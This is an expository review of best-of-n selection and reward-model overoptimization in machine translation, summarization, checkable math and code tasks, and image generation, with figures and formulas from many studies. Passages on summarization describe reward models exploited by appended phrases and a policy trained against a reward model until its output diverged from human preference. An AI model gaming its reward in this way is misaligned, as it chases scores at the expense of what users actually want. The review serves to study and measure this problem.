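TransRubric is more consistent than people. When it scored the same translation ten times, the standard deviation averaged 3.31 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.57 points among ten professional annotators. It did less well at choosing the better of two translations, agreeing with the experts' verdict 59.91% of the time. The annotators averaged 54.7%, even though the experts had derived their verdict from the annotators' own scores. Consistency has a drawback in re-ranking, because a judge that repeats the same mistake will keep selecting the same kind of bad translation.

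### The 2026 competition

The 2026 organizers presented their findings in Budapest in November, in a paper subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale" (as listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*). In the human evaluation, PseudoRef, whose translations Kanojia and colleagues selected from pools of 26 candidates, did well only where the chosen translation came from a leading model.

The makeup of that entry suggests how indirect and direct interference can combine. The system selected final translations mainly by MetricX, penalizing output in the wrong language and using other scores to break near-ties. It chose TranslateGemma's translation for 809 of the 3,277 documents and HY-MT1.5's for 559. Both are open models built specifically for translation, and each supplied one candidate per document, so two of the 26 candidates accounted for 42% of the choices. GPT-5.5 supplied up to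 five candidates per document but was chosen only 764 times.

Kanojia and colleagues point out that developers may have tuned the competing generators on the same families of metrics later used to select among them. If that happened here, a translation model could score higher on MetricX for reasons that have little to do with quality. The two models may also simply be good translators, but the human ratings suggest that MetricX overrated at least some of their output.

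The team had chosen MetricX because it best matched the human ratings from 2025. Across seven language pairs, Kendall's tau between each metric's ranking of the systems and the human ranking was 0.29 for MetricX, 0.17 for CometKiwi and 0.12 for xCOMET. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.29 means that the metric orders about 65% of pairs of systems the same way people do. The metrics did badly even on excellent translations. For Czech–German, the best-rated candidates averaged 98.7 out of 100 with human raters but only 0.446 on xCOMET's scale from 0 to 1.

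On the 2026 candidates, the three metrics agreed closely, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.87. Kanojia and colleagues attribute this to the broken translations in the pools, which every metric can detect. Agreement about broken translations is weak evidence that a second metric can check the first one's choice between two good ones.

WMT also tests the metrics themselves, and *Hy-MT3* reproduces the official 2026 figures for eight translation directions. In the table, the system column shows soft pairwise accuracy. The other column shows how well differences in a metric's scores correlate with differences in human scores for translations that raters saw on the same screen. This is closer to the comparison made in re-ranking.

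| Metric | Uses a reference | Systems | Translations on one screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | No | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | No | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| xCOMET-XXL | Yes | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| CometKiwi-22 | No | 0.724 | 0.426 |

Surprisingly, chrF ranked whole systems better than any of the three COMET-family metrics. Interference could be the reason, because developers often select and train with COMET and its relatives and rarely with chrF. But changes to the 2026 task could also have hurt older learned metrics. It added languages such as Kazakh and Belarusian and counted a failure to follow instructions as a translation error. The figures aren't enough to separate these explanations, but the lack of a reference can't be CometKiwi's main problem, because the two best judges had no reference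 either.

Language-model judges would be the natural choice for selecting translations now, and some teams already use them. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in which a language-model judge chose among candidate translations. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), another language-model judge ranked the competing systems in 21 language pairs. The UvA-MT entry placed between first and ninth, with an average rank of 5.0. Because language-model judges both selected the translations and ranked the systems, that average may overstate the entry's quality, much as CometKiwi may have overstated Tower-v2's.

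The same ranking gives a reason to wait for human ratings. Machine translations corrected by people had an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, while translations people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The judge may have been right to rank corrected texts above first drafts. It may instead have favoured translations that stay close to the structure of the source, as corrected machine output usually does, and given freer human translations worse ranks. If so, selecting by such a judge would push a system towards literal translations while its scores kept rising.

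## Answers chosen by a reward model as the number of candidates grows

Re-ranking favours the target metric more strongly as the number of candidates grows. With 10,000 candidates rather than two, the top-scoring answer scores far above what the generator normally writes, but the pool is also more likely to contain an answer that the reward model badly overrates, which can then be selected. In some experiments quality kept rising with the size of the pool, while in others it levelled off or fell.

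### Measuring the pressure of selection

Researchers usually express this pressure as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection has shifted the system's outputs from those the generator would produce by itself. If π(y) is the probability that the generator writes y, and π_n(y) is the probability that best-of-n returns it, then

KL = Σ π_n(y) log [π_n(y) / π(y)], summed over all outputs y

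The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and it is zero if selection changes nothing.

For best-of-n, the sum reduces to a short formula. Let u be the share of the generator's outputs that a given output outscores. For a single random output, every value of u from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For the best of n, u has the density n·u^(n−1), which piles up near 1. The divergence is then

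KL = ∫ n·u^(n−1) log(n·u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n−1)/n

| Candidates (n) | KL (nats) | Chance of outscoring a fresh sample (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 88.9 |
| 32 | 2.50 | 97.0 |
| 128 | 3.86 | 99.2 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 99.9 |

In large pools, each doubling adds only about 0.7 nats, so the pressure grows much more slowly than the cost.

Many papers treated the KL formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. It is exact if no two samples are ever identical or tied in score, and nearly exact if repeats are very unlikely, as with long chatbot answers. For short outputs, it can be far too high. Suppose a generator has two equally likely outputs and the metric prefers one of them. Best-of-8 returns the preferred output almost every time, so the true KL is 0.67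 nats, while the formula gives 1.20. The true value never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, for any number of candidates, because selection can at most make the preferred output certain.

The formula also doesn't depend on the metric. Picking whichever of 128 long answers comes last in alphabetical order produces the same 3.86 nats as picking with an excellent reward model. KL is useful for comparing pool sizes, but it doesn't measure whether the answers are improving.

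### Why the target score hides a decline

A pool of n + 1 candidates includes the first n, so its highest score can't be lower:

max M over the first n candidates ≤ max M over the first n + 1

Adding candidates to a pool never lowers its highest score if the metric scores each candidate separately, however bad the metric is. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quit While You're Ahead* that QE scores therefore always favour the largest pool. MBR decoding is a partial exception, because each new candidate changes the scores of the old ones. A developer who plots only the target score against the number of candidates will see it rise and gradually flatten, even if the answers are getting worse.

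Win rates have the same problem if the target metric determines the winner. The highest-scoring of 128 answers beats a fresh sample on the reward model's scores 99.2% of the time, even if people would prefer the fresh sample.

Researchers need a second measure of quality to find the number of candidates at which quality starts to fall. An automatic measure is easy to compute for many pool sizes, because they can generate one large pool and repeatedly draw smaller pools from it. Human ratings cost more with each pool size tested, so few studies plot them against pool size.

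### Summaries chosen by ROUGE or by a reward model

One of those curves comes from OpenAI. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected about 65,000 human choices between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained reward models on these choices by minimizing

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀))

where x is the post, y₁ the summary that the person preferred, y₀ the other one and r the reward. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference in reward into a probability, so the loss is large when the model confidently prefers the wrong summary.

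The researchers then used either ROUGE or one of three reward models to choose among up to 2,048 summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter language model. With ROUGE, people's preference for the chosen summaries peaked at a smaller number of candidates than with any reward model, and at a substantially lower level. Beyond the peak, adding candidates also made the chosen summaries worse much faster with ROUGE. ROUGE did worse even though it scored each candidate against a human-written summary.

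The difference arises partly because ROUGE can help to avoid poor summaries but is little use for choosing among good ones. On pairs of summaries from ordinary supervised models, ROUGE agreed with the human labelers about 57% of the time. On pairs from a better model, trained with human feedback, it agreed about 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the reward models agreed 62% of the time.

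The reward models had weaknesses too. Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to summaries of stories from a forum where people share embarrassing experiences rather than ask for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered summary higher than the original about two-thirds of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so about a quarter of the time. If one candidate in 500 ended with this kind of question, a pool of eight would have a less than 2% chance of including at least one, while a pool of 2,048 would have a 98% chance.

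The paper's most striking decline came from training rather than best-of-n. When the researchers trained a model to score well on an earlier reward model, its summaries improved at first, then worsened until reward and human preference were negatively correlated. One of the resulting models had a KL divergence of 250 nats. Best-of-n would need about 10^109 candidates to reach that divergence, so this decline is poor evidence about re-ranking.

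### A large reward model in place of people

To trace the decline in detail without paying for so many ratings, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The proxy chose the answer, and the gold model then scored it.

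The gold score rose with n and later fell. With d = √KL, and with the generator's average score set to zero, the curve that fitted best was

R(d) = d(α − βd)

The first term, αd, is the gain from selection, and the second, βd², is a loss that grows in proportion to KL. The gold score peaks at α²/(4β), when d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, or four times the KL, the loss cancels the entire gain.

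The next table uses made-up values to show how much β matters. Both columns have α = 1.

| n | Gold score, β = 0.25 | Gold score, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | −0.52 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 | −1.84 |

With the smaller β, the peak comes at about 147 candidates, and 1,000 candidates do almost as well. With the larger β, the peak comes at about six candidates, and 1,000 do much worse than no selection.

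Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for pools of up to 1,000 candidates. They then tested it on pools of up to 60,000, about 10 nats, and it predicted the gold scores well. This is good evidence that the formula holds beyond the data used to choose it, at least for these models.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, which delays the decline. More training data also gave better gold scores and a smaller decline, although the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Training on four times as many different pairs helped, even though going over the same pairs four times didn't.

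When the same proxy chose answers from generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both. The larger generator gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with.

These smooth curves are averages over many questions, and the curves for individual questions are much more erratic. The table shows what a 12-million-parameter proxy chose for one question, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

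| n | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy selects the right answer at n = 10 but a different one by n = 30, even though the proxy score never falls. The last row also shows a weakness of the whole experiment, since the gold model scores the pothole above the sponge and few people would agree with that ranking.

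The gold standard is itself a reward model, so its mistakes count as correct. The proxies have the same basic architecture and were trained on its labels, so they probably share some of those mistakes. Human ratings might peak at a smaller number of candidates than the gold model's scores do. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not carry over to real use because the reward models are similar, and that their experiment doesn't capture differences between the labels and what people want.

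### Whether the highest-scoring answers are really the best

Tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, don't need a gold model. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses best-of-n on such tasks by comparing the highest-scoring correct answer with the highest-scoring wrong one. As n grows, accuracy can rise steadily, dip before it rises, rise before it falls, or fall from the start.

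The step from one candidate to two improves accuracy if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. In very large pools, what matters is which group has the more extreme high scores. Suppose that both groups' scores follow bell curves, with means μ_c for correct answers and μ_w for wrong ones, and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

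n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

Suppose the means differ by 1 and σ_c is 1. If σ_w is 1.3, n* is about 260, and a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one 73% of the time. If σ_w is 1.5, n* is only about 7, but the correct answer still wins 71% of the time. Two reward models could therefore look about equally good in a test on pairs of answers and still need very different limits on pool size. The formula is approximate, especially for small pools, and n* isn't exactly the best pool size. The formula also doesn't apply to scores with heavy tails, where extreme errors are fairly common.

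The top of the ranking can also be checked directly. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, call their test tail calibration. If Q(u) is the average true quality of the answers that outscore a share u of the others, then the expected quality of best-of-n is

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

As n grows, the weight n·u^(n−1) moves towards the top of the ranking. V can only turn down if Q turns down somewhere.

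Suppose a reward model ranks four answers to each of many questions, and 20%, 50%, 80% and 50% of the answers are correct, from the lowest rank to the highest. A random answer is correct 50% of the time. The higher-ranked of two random answers is correct 60% of the time, the highest-ranked of three 57.5%, and the highest-ranked of all four only 50%. The reward model is helpful over most of the ranking, but the top-ranked answer is no more likely to be correct than a random one.

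Gui and colleagues applied the test to public data with 32 answers per question, covering five tasks and 13 reward models. For each of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers with the average for the same question. The top four were worse than average in only six combinations, all on a programming task.

One of the six reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, gave its best results with 2 candidates and had lost 5.9 percentage points by 32. With three others, selecting from any number of candidates was worse than taking a single random program. At 32 candidates, the loss was 17.1 points for InternLM2-7B, 16.5 for Starling-7B and 7.6 for Nemotron-340B, despite Nemotron's 340 billion parameters.

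In mathematics, the researchers used larger pools, with 256 answers per question, and four reward models. When the reward model was given both the question and the answer, accuracy never fell by a statistically significant amount. When it was given only the answer, accuracy declined for one of the four, Tulu, peaking at n = 4 and falling 6 points by n = 256. Hiding the question may not have been the cause, though, because the decline was no longer significant when the researchers kept the usual chat format and replaced the question with a fixed placeholder.

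These results suggest that serious declines are uncommon with current reward models on checkable tasks at moderate pool sizes. They don't rule out declines in larger pools, and Gui and colleagues prove that no curve from a finite pool can. For example, if a reward model misjudges only the answers it ranks in the top 0.1%, a pool of 32 has a 3% chance of including such an answer, while a pool of 1,000 has a 63% chance.

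Their test also needs answers that someone has already marked as correct or wrong. It was about as good as ordinary ranking accuracy at predicting which combinations would benefit from a smaller pool, but it also indicates where to stop increasing n. When the researchers used half of the data to set a limit on n, accuracy on the other half rose by an average of about 9 percentage points across the six problem combinations. Other remedies, including HedgeTune and the pessimistic selection in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), change how the system selects an answer.

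### Translation pools of up to 1,024 candidates

Three recent translation studies used pools of up to 512 or 1,024 candidates, but none of them has human ratings for the sizes in between. When Tan and colleagues selected by CometKiwi, their 7-billion-parameter generator gave these English–Chinese results:

| n | BLEU | chrF++ | XCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.2 | 29.7 | 73.62 | 3.10 |
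| 8 | 35.8 | 30.5 | 77.00 | 2.52 |
| 1,024 | 35.4 | 30.5 | 79.12 | 2.31 |

The first eight of 1,024 candidates produced almost three-quarters of the improvement in MetricX. Averaged over six language pairs with plenty of training data, the learned metrics were still rising at 1,024 candidates, while BLEU and chrF++ peaked at 16 to 32 and then fell slightly.

The human ratings of the English–Japanese translations cover only n = 1 and n = 1,024, so quality could have peaked anywhere in between.

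Chen and colleagues compared pools of 512 candidates with smaller ones. Their method, QUIT, generates eight candidates at a time and stops when the best score has changed by no more than 0.001 over a set number of batches. The number of candidates differs between sentences, and a higher set number of batches gives larger pools. The table shows results for QE re-ranking with Hy-MT2, a specialized translation model, on the 2024 WMT test set. GEMBA is a language-model judge that counts errors, so scores closer to zero are better.

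| Candidates per sentence | CometKiwi (target) | chrF++ | XCOMET | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 32 | 0.8290 | 48.77 | 0.8814 | −2.03 |
| At least 64 | 0.8317 | 48.54 | 0.8821 | −2.06 |
| At least 128 | 0.8342 | 48.19 | 0.8816 | −2.16 |
| All 512 | 0.8366 | 47.67 | 0.8801 | −2.37 |

Every increase in pool size raised the target score and lowered both chrF++ and GEMBA. XCOMET, which belongs to the same family as the target, barely changed. Good but unusual wording could explain the drop in chrF++, but there is no obvious reason it would lower GEMBA, which uses a language model as the judge. The larger pools probably made these translations slightly worse.

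The pattern didn't hold everywhere. With Qwen3, a weaker general-purpose generator, XCOMET and MetricX scores kept improving up to 512 candidates, while GEMBA scores were best with at least 128. On the harder 2025 test set, GEMBA scores improved up to 512 candidates for TranslateGemma but worsened for Hy-MT2. These results fit the earlier evidence that selection helps most when the generator's ordinary output is poor.

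MBR decoding with COMET was much less sensitive to pool size. For Hy-MT2 on the 2024 test set, GEMBA was −1.78 with the smallest pools and −1.79 with all 512 candidates, and the other metrics were almost as steady. Most of the extra computation for larger pools was therefore wasted. The whole process ran more than five times as fast with the smallest pools.

*Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* found that automatic scores for whole documents were still rising at 32 candidates. That pool is too small to show whether the scores would later fall, as BLEU and chrF++ did in the sentence-level tests.

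Individual sentences can also differ widely from the average curve. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues found that most sentences gained little beyond 128 candidates, but others kept improving. The generator's uncertainty predicted fairly well how much a sentence would gain from MBR decoding, but it correlated only weakly with the number of candidates needed to get most of that gain (rank correlations of 0.13 to 0.23).

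The first few candidates were a better indication of which sentences would gain from a larger pool. When the researchers expanded some pools from eight to 256, MBR decoding generally gained most on sentences whose first eight translations differed most in meaning. The researchers measured these gains with COMET-22, the same metric they used to select translations, so a human reader might not notice them.

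## Images chosen by a single image score

Selecting images by an automatic score gives results much like those for text. The target score rises sharply, most other scores rise a little, and a few fall. With images, unlike text, matching the prompt and looking good are separate aims, so a lower score on one of them can reflect a real loss rather than a fault in the metric. Human ratings are scarcer than in translation, and most of the evidence comes from checking one automatic score against another.

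### From random noise to a pool of images

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. To make a new image, it starts from random noise and removes a little at each of several dozen steps, following the prompt, until a clean picture remains. Many samplers add no further randomness, so for a given prompt the starting noise determines the image. Different starting noises therefore produce a pool of candidate images, and choosing a noise means choosing an image.

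In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) selected images from FLUX.1-dev, a widely used open model, for the 200 varied prompts in the DrawBench test set. The baseline was one image per prompt, made in 30 denoising steps. They allowed 2,880 steps per prompt for selection, enough for 96 candidates.

One of the three scores used as targets, the aesthetic predictor, estimates how highly people would rate a picture's looks on a scale from 0 to 10. It doesn't take the prompt as input, so failing to match the prompt doesn't lower a picture's score.

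CLIPScore measures how well the picture matches the prompt. It relies on CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors and gives matching pairs similar directions:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(image, prompt), 0)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. According to *Human Preference Score* (2023), CLIPScore is not sensitive to how attractive an image is.

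ImageReward is a reward model for images, trained on human ratings and rankings based on prompt match, visual quality and harmlessness, so it covers some of what the other two measure.

Ma and colleagues also had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, grade each image for accuracy to the prompt, originality, visual quality, internal consistency and emotional resonance. They treated its overall grade, out of 100, as a stand-in for human preference and used no human raters.

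### How each score affected the others

These are the results of re-ranking the 96 candidates by each score. The last row selects by a combination of all three scores.

| Selected by | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Language-model grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
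| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| All three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Selecting images by the aesthetic predictor lowered CLIPScore by about 3%, and selecting them by CLIPScore lowered the aesthetic score by about 2%. Both scores use image features from the same type of CLIP model, so metrics that share an architecture don't necessarily rise together, although related learned metrics usually did in translation.

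ImageReward was the only single score that raised every measure when used to select images, although the aesthetic score rose by just 0.02. Selecting by CLIPScore also raised ImageReward, from 0.97 to 1.22, while selecting by aesthetic score barely changed it. ImageReward therefore seems to depend more on how well an image matches the prompt than on how attractive it is, at least on these prompts.

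The language-model grade rose regardless of which score was used to select the images. Ma and colleagues break the grade down only for the combined score, with 64 candidates. Originality rose from 67.58 to 75.38, emotional resonance from 73.99 to 79.34, and accuracy to the prompt from 89.35 to 93.83. Visual quality rose by only 0.57 points, and consistency did not rise. Almost three-quarters of the improvement came from originality and emotional resonance, the two aspects on which people would probably disagree most. A human study would be especially useful because the grader may simply give higher grades to striking images.

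With selection from just four candidates, the smaller model PixArt-Σ matched or beat a single FLUX image on all three scores and on the overall grade, using about a tenth of the computation. Its prompt accuracy was still lower, at 87.88 against 89.35, and even selecting from 64 candidates only raised it to FLUX's level. A user who cares mainly about prompt accuracy would therefore have little reason to switch from FLUX.

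### A real trade-off between looks and accuracy

A selected translation's lower BLEU score may reflect only a change of wording. Selecting images for looks, however, can lower CLIPScore because the predictor doesn't use the prompt. The most attractive of 96 images will sometimes omit something the prompt describes.

A second experiment, using 1,800 prompts from T2I-CompBench, supports this. The benchmark uses other models to check whether an image has the right colors, shapes, textures, positions and numbers of objects. Each image was selected from 64 candidates, and higher scores are better throughout.

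| Selected by | Color | Shape | Texture | Position | Number | Complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.769 | 0.519 | 0.629 | 0.243 | 0.617 | 0.360 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 0.762 | 0.512 | 0.583 | 0.259 | 0.616 | 0.347 |
| CLIPScore | 0.801 | 0.572 | 0.701 | 0.299 | 0.646 | 0.370 |
| ImageReward | 0.830 | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.315 | 0.679 | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.820 | 0.596 | 0.720 | 0.304 | 0.662 | 0.375 |

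Selecting images for their looks lowered five of the six measures, and texture fell most. Like CLIPScore, this separate set of checks indicates that the prettier images followed their prompts less well. Ma and colleagues describe the gains from selecting by CLIPScore as marginal, but they were between about half and three-quarters of those from ImageReward. The figure for complex prompts slightly overstates the gain from CLIPScore, because that measure is partly based on CLIPScore.

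There is less evidence that choosing images by CLIPScore makes them look worse. The aesthetic score fell, but no second measure of looks confirms the loss. The aesthetic predictor tends to favor stylized pictures, so it could also penalize a plain image that shows exactly what the user wanted.

### Refining the noise instead of drawing more

Plain selection draws every starting noise independently. Ma and colleagues also tried two methods that use the scores to guide the search. Zero-order search starts with one noise, generates images from slightly altered versions of it, and repeats from the version whose image scores best. Search over paths adds fresh noise to half-finished images, removes some noise, keeps the most promising results, and repeats until the images are clean.

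Zero-order search and search over paths both stay close to where they started, which the researchers hoped would make a score's biases harder to exploit. With the same budget, both raised the target score slightly less than plain selection did. When ImageReward was the target, zero-order search reached 1.50 and search over paths 1.49, compared with 1.58 for plain selection.

For text prompts, at least, the simplest method worked best. Whether images were chosen by one of the three single scores or by their combination, the language-model grade was lower with the two guided methods, zero-order search and search over paths, than with the simplest method. The difference ranged from 0.1 to 1.3 points across the eight comparisons. When the aesthetic predictor was the target, CLIPScore fell to 0.69 with zero-order search and 0.70 with search over paths.

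### Less variety among the selected images

A score computed on one image at a time doesn't measure whether the selected images all look alike. Ma and colleagues measured this with a model that generates images of objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, given only a label such as "Siberian husky". They selected the images that a classifier recognized with the most confidence, then compared them as a set with real photographs.

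With more searching, precision (the share of generated images that resemble real ones) rose, but recall (the share of the real images' variety that the generated set covers) fell. For example, the most recognizable image of a husky is likely to show the dog standing and facing the camera, so a set of such images would leave out sleeping dogs and puppies.

The two usual summary scores for image sets are Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier recognizes the images easily, and Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of the generated set with those of real photographs. Inception Score kept improving, but FID eventually got worse. Zero-order search reduced this problem, but only when each step made a small change to the noise.

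In another test, Ma and colleagues chose images to keep the statistics of the whole set close to those of real photographs, and FID improved steadily. The selection targeted FID, but the test shows that a selection rule can take variety into account.

With text prompts and small pools, selection reduces variety only slightly. In *Is It the Agent or the Retry?*, Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) generated images one at a time, had a vision-language model check each against the prompt, and kept the first that passed, allowing four or five attempts. Variety among the images for one prompt, measured by how much their CLIP vectors differed, fell by 1 to 5%. A designer who asks for four alternatives might notice the drop, though someone who needs a single picture would not.

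### Combining the scores

The three scores have different scales, so Ma and colleagues combined them by rank. They ranked the candidates on each score and selected the image with the best average rank. An image ranked 4th on all three scores beats one ranked 1st, 2nd and 20th.

On DrawBench, selecting by the combination avoided the losses from selecting by the aesthetic predictor or CLIPScore alone, and it produced the highest language-model grade, 88.18. That grade is the only independent evidence for the combination, because the other three measures are the ones it was selecting for. But on T2I-CompBench, ImageReward alone did better in all six categories. A third of the combination's weight went to the aesthetic predictor, which does not help get the number of objects right.

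*(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) reports a similar advantage for combining scores. Its generator builds an image token by token, and the experiment guided a beam search with each of eight scores and with their combination, which intervenes more than selecting among finished images. Each score did best on its own measure, all of them improved on unguided output, and the combination had the best average rank. Again, this ranking was based mostly on the same measures that went into the combination.

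### More recent selectors

Vision-language models, which can answer questions about a picture, are now often used to select images. In *Flash-BoN*, Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) made many quick drafts of an image, selected one and finished it at full quality. When they used the same score to select and evaluate the images, ImageReward rose by 270%, HPSv3 (another preference model) by 40%, and VQAScore by 26%. VQAScore is based on a model's answer to whether the image shows what the prompt says. Selecting with general vision-language models raised each of the three scores by 6 to 14%.

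The 270% figure makes a moderate gain look enormous, because ImageReward's scale has no natural zero and the baseline score was low. The steadier gains across all three scores are more convincing, although every evaluation in this comparison was automatic.

These selectors also often give the top candidates the same score. When Rawal and colleagues asked a model to score candidates from 1 to 10, more than 80% of prompts had a tie for first place, and about 30% had at least 20 candidates sharing the top score. They broke these ties by having the model compare the tied candidates in pairs.

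Xu and colleagues show how much depends on the selector's accuracy. If a correct image passes the check with probability τ₁ and a wrong one with probability τ₀, then with unlimited attempts

odds that the accepted image is correct = odds for a single image × τ₁/τ₀

On images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, one checker passed 81% of correct images and 5% of wrong ones. If half of the images for a prompt were correct, about 94% of the images it accepted would be correct. A more general model passed 95% of correct images and 40% of wrong ones, so only about 70% of the images it accepted would be correct. The first checker had an advantage because its training data resembled the benchmark.

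With that checker, Stable Diffusion's accuracy on GenEval, a benchmark for objects, counts, colors and positions, rose from 0.678 to 0.799. PickScore, HPSv2.1 and ImageReward, three automatic measures of human preference, also rose slightly. Selecting for accuracy apparently didn't make the images less appealing, but no people rated them, and all three measures also reward matching the prompt, which could hide a small loss in visual appeal.

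### What people saw in the selected images

An older study, *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023), introduced PickScore, a metric trained on more than half a million choices that users of a web app made between two images. The researchers generated 100 images for each of 100 prompts by combining five starting noises with 20 wordings of the prompt. Their friends and colleagues compared the image that scored highest on PickScore with four alternatives.

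| Alternative | Raters preferred PickScore's choice (%) |
|---|---|
| Random image, original wording | 71.4 |
| Random image, random wording | 82.0 |
| Aesthetic predictor's choice | 85.1 |
| CLIP's choice | 71.3 |

Selecting by PickScore clearly produced images that people liked better. The other rows suggest that the choice of score mattered a lot. PickScore's choice beat the aesthetic predictor's at least as often as it beat a random image from the same pool, so selecting for looks alone may not have helped. CLIP's choices did about as well as unselected images made with the original wording. These comparisons are indirect, because raters never saw the aesthetic or CLIP choices next to random images.

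PickScore is much less useful for getting the details of a prompt right. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) selected from 16 Stable Diffusion images for each of 398 prompts that specified objects, counts, colors or positions. An image counted as correct only if two automatic judges passed it.

| Selected by | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| No selection | 41.2 |
| PickScore | 46.5 |
| CLIPScore | 47.2 |
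| Vision-language model | 58.8 |
| The judges themselves | 75.6 |

People then compared the vision-language model's choices with single images from a version of Stable Diffusion trained by reinforcement learning to satisfy GenEval. They found 70.4% of the selected images correct and 75.9% of the trained model's. This compares selection with training, so it doesn't show how much selection improves on an unselected image.

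The human labels also showed that both automatic judges were biased. One judge was a vision-language model, like the selector, but from a different family. It passed 41 of the 118 selected images that people called wrong, but only 18 of the trained model's 96 wrong images, because the selector had already picked images whose faults such models overlook. By this judge's scores, selection was 0.5 points ahead, while by the human labels it was 5.5 points behind. The other judge used an object detector, much like the reward in training, and erred in the opposite direction, with selection 10.8 points behind. Both results are examples of metric interference, which can therefore favor either side of a comparison.

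A better selector can't help when none of the generated images is correct. For prompts that specified a spatial arrangement, such as one object left of another, a person looking through eight unselected images found a correct one for 52% of prompts, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 92%. For some prompts, such as a green laptop left of a pink pizza, Bhatnagar found no correct image in 1,024 attempts.

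## Why gains on one metric carry over to some measures and not others

Selecting images for aesthetic quality made them match their prompts less well, while selecting them by ImageReward raised every score. Results for translations and summaries were similarly mixed. A short formula explains much of this variation. It predicts the change in another measure from how strongly that measure correlates with the target metric among candidates for the same input, and from the number of candidates.

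### The selection formula

Suppose that the target metric M and another measure H are jointly normal across the outputs a generator could produce for one input. This means that each follows a bell curve and that a straight line describes the relation between them. Let σ_M be the standard deviation of M, and let e_n be the average of the highest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Compared with a random candidate, the best of n by M then scores higher by

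gain in M = σ_M × e_n

The value of e_n is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.42 for eight and 2.59 for 128, so it grows more and more slowly.

The line that best predicts H from M has slope Cov(M, H)/σ_M². The covariance, Cov(M, H), is positive if the two tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Whatever the line fails to predict is unrelated to M, so selecting by M leaves it unchanged on average. The change in H is therefore the slope times the gain in M:

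change in H = [Cov(M, H)/σ_M²] × σ_M × e_n = [Cov(M, H)/σ_M] × e_n

Selecting by H would raise H by σ_H × e_n. Dividing the gain in H from selecting by M by this amount gives Cov(M, H)/(σ_M × σ_H), the within-pool correlation of M and H. If that correlation is 0.3, selecting by M produces 30% of the gain in H that selecting by H would, whatever the pool size.

Ma and colleagues' published image scores allow a rough test of the formula. Because correlation is symmetric, the formula implies that each pair of scores gives the same fraction in both directions.

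| Pair of scores | Effect of the first on the second | Effect of the second on the first |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor, CLIPScore | −0.18 | −0.19 |
| Aesthetic predictor, ImageReward | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| CLIPScore, ImageReward | 0.41 | 0.27 |

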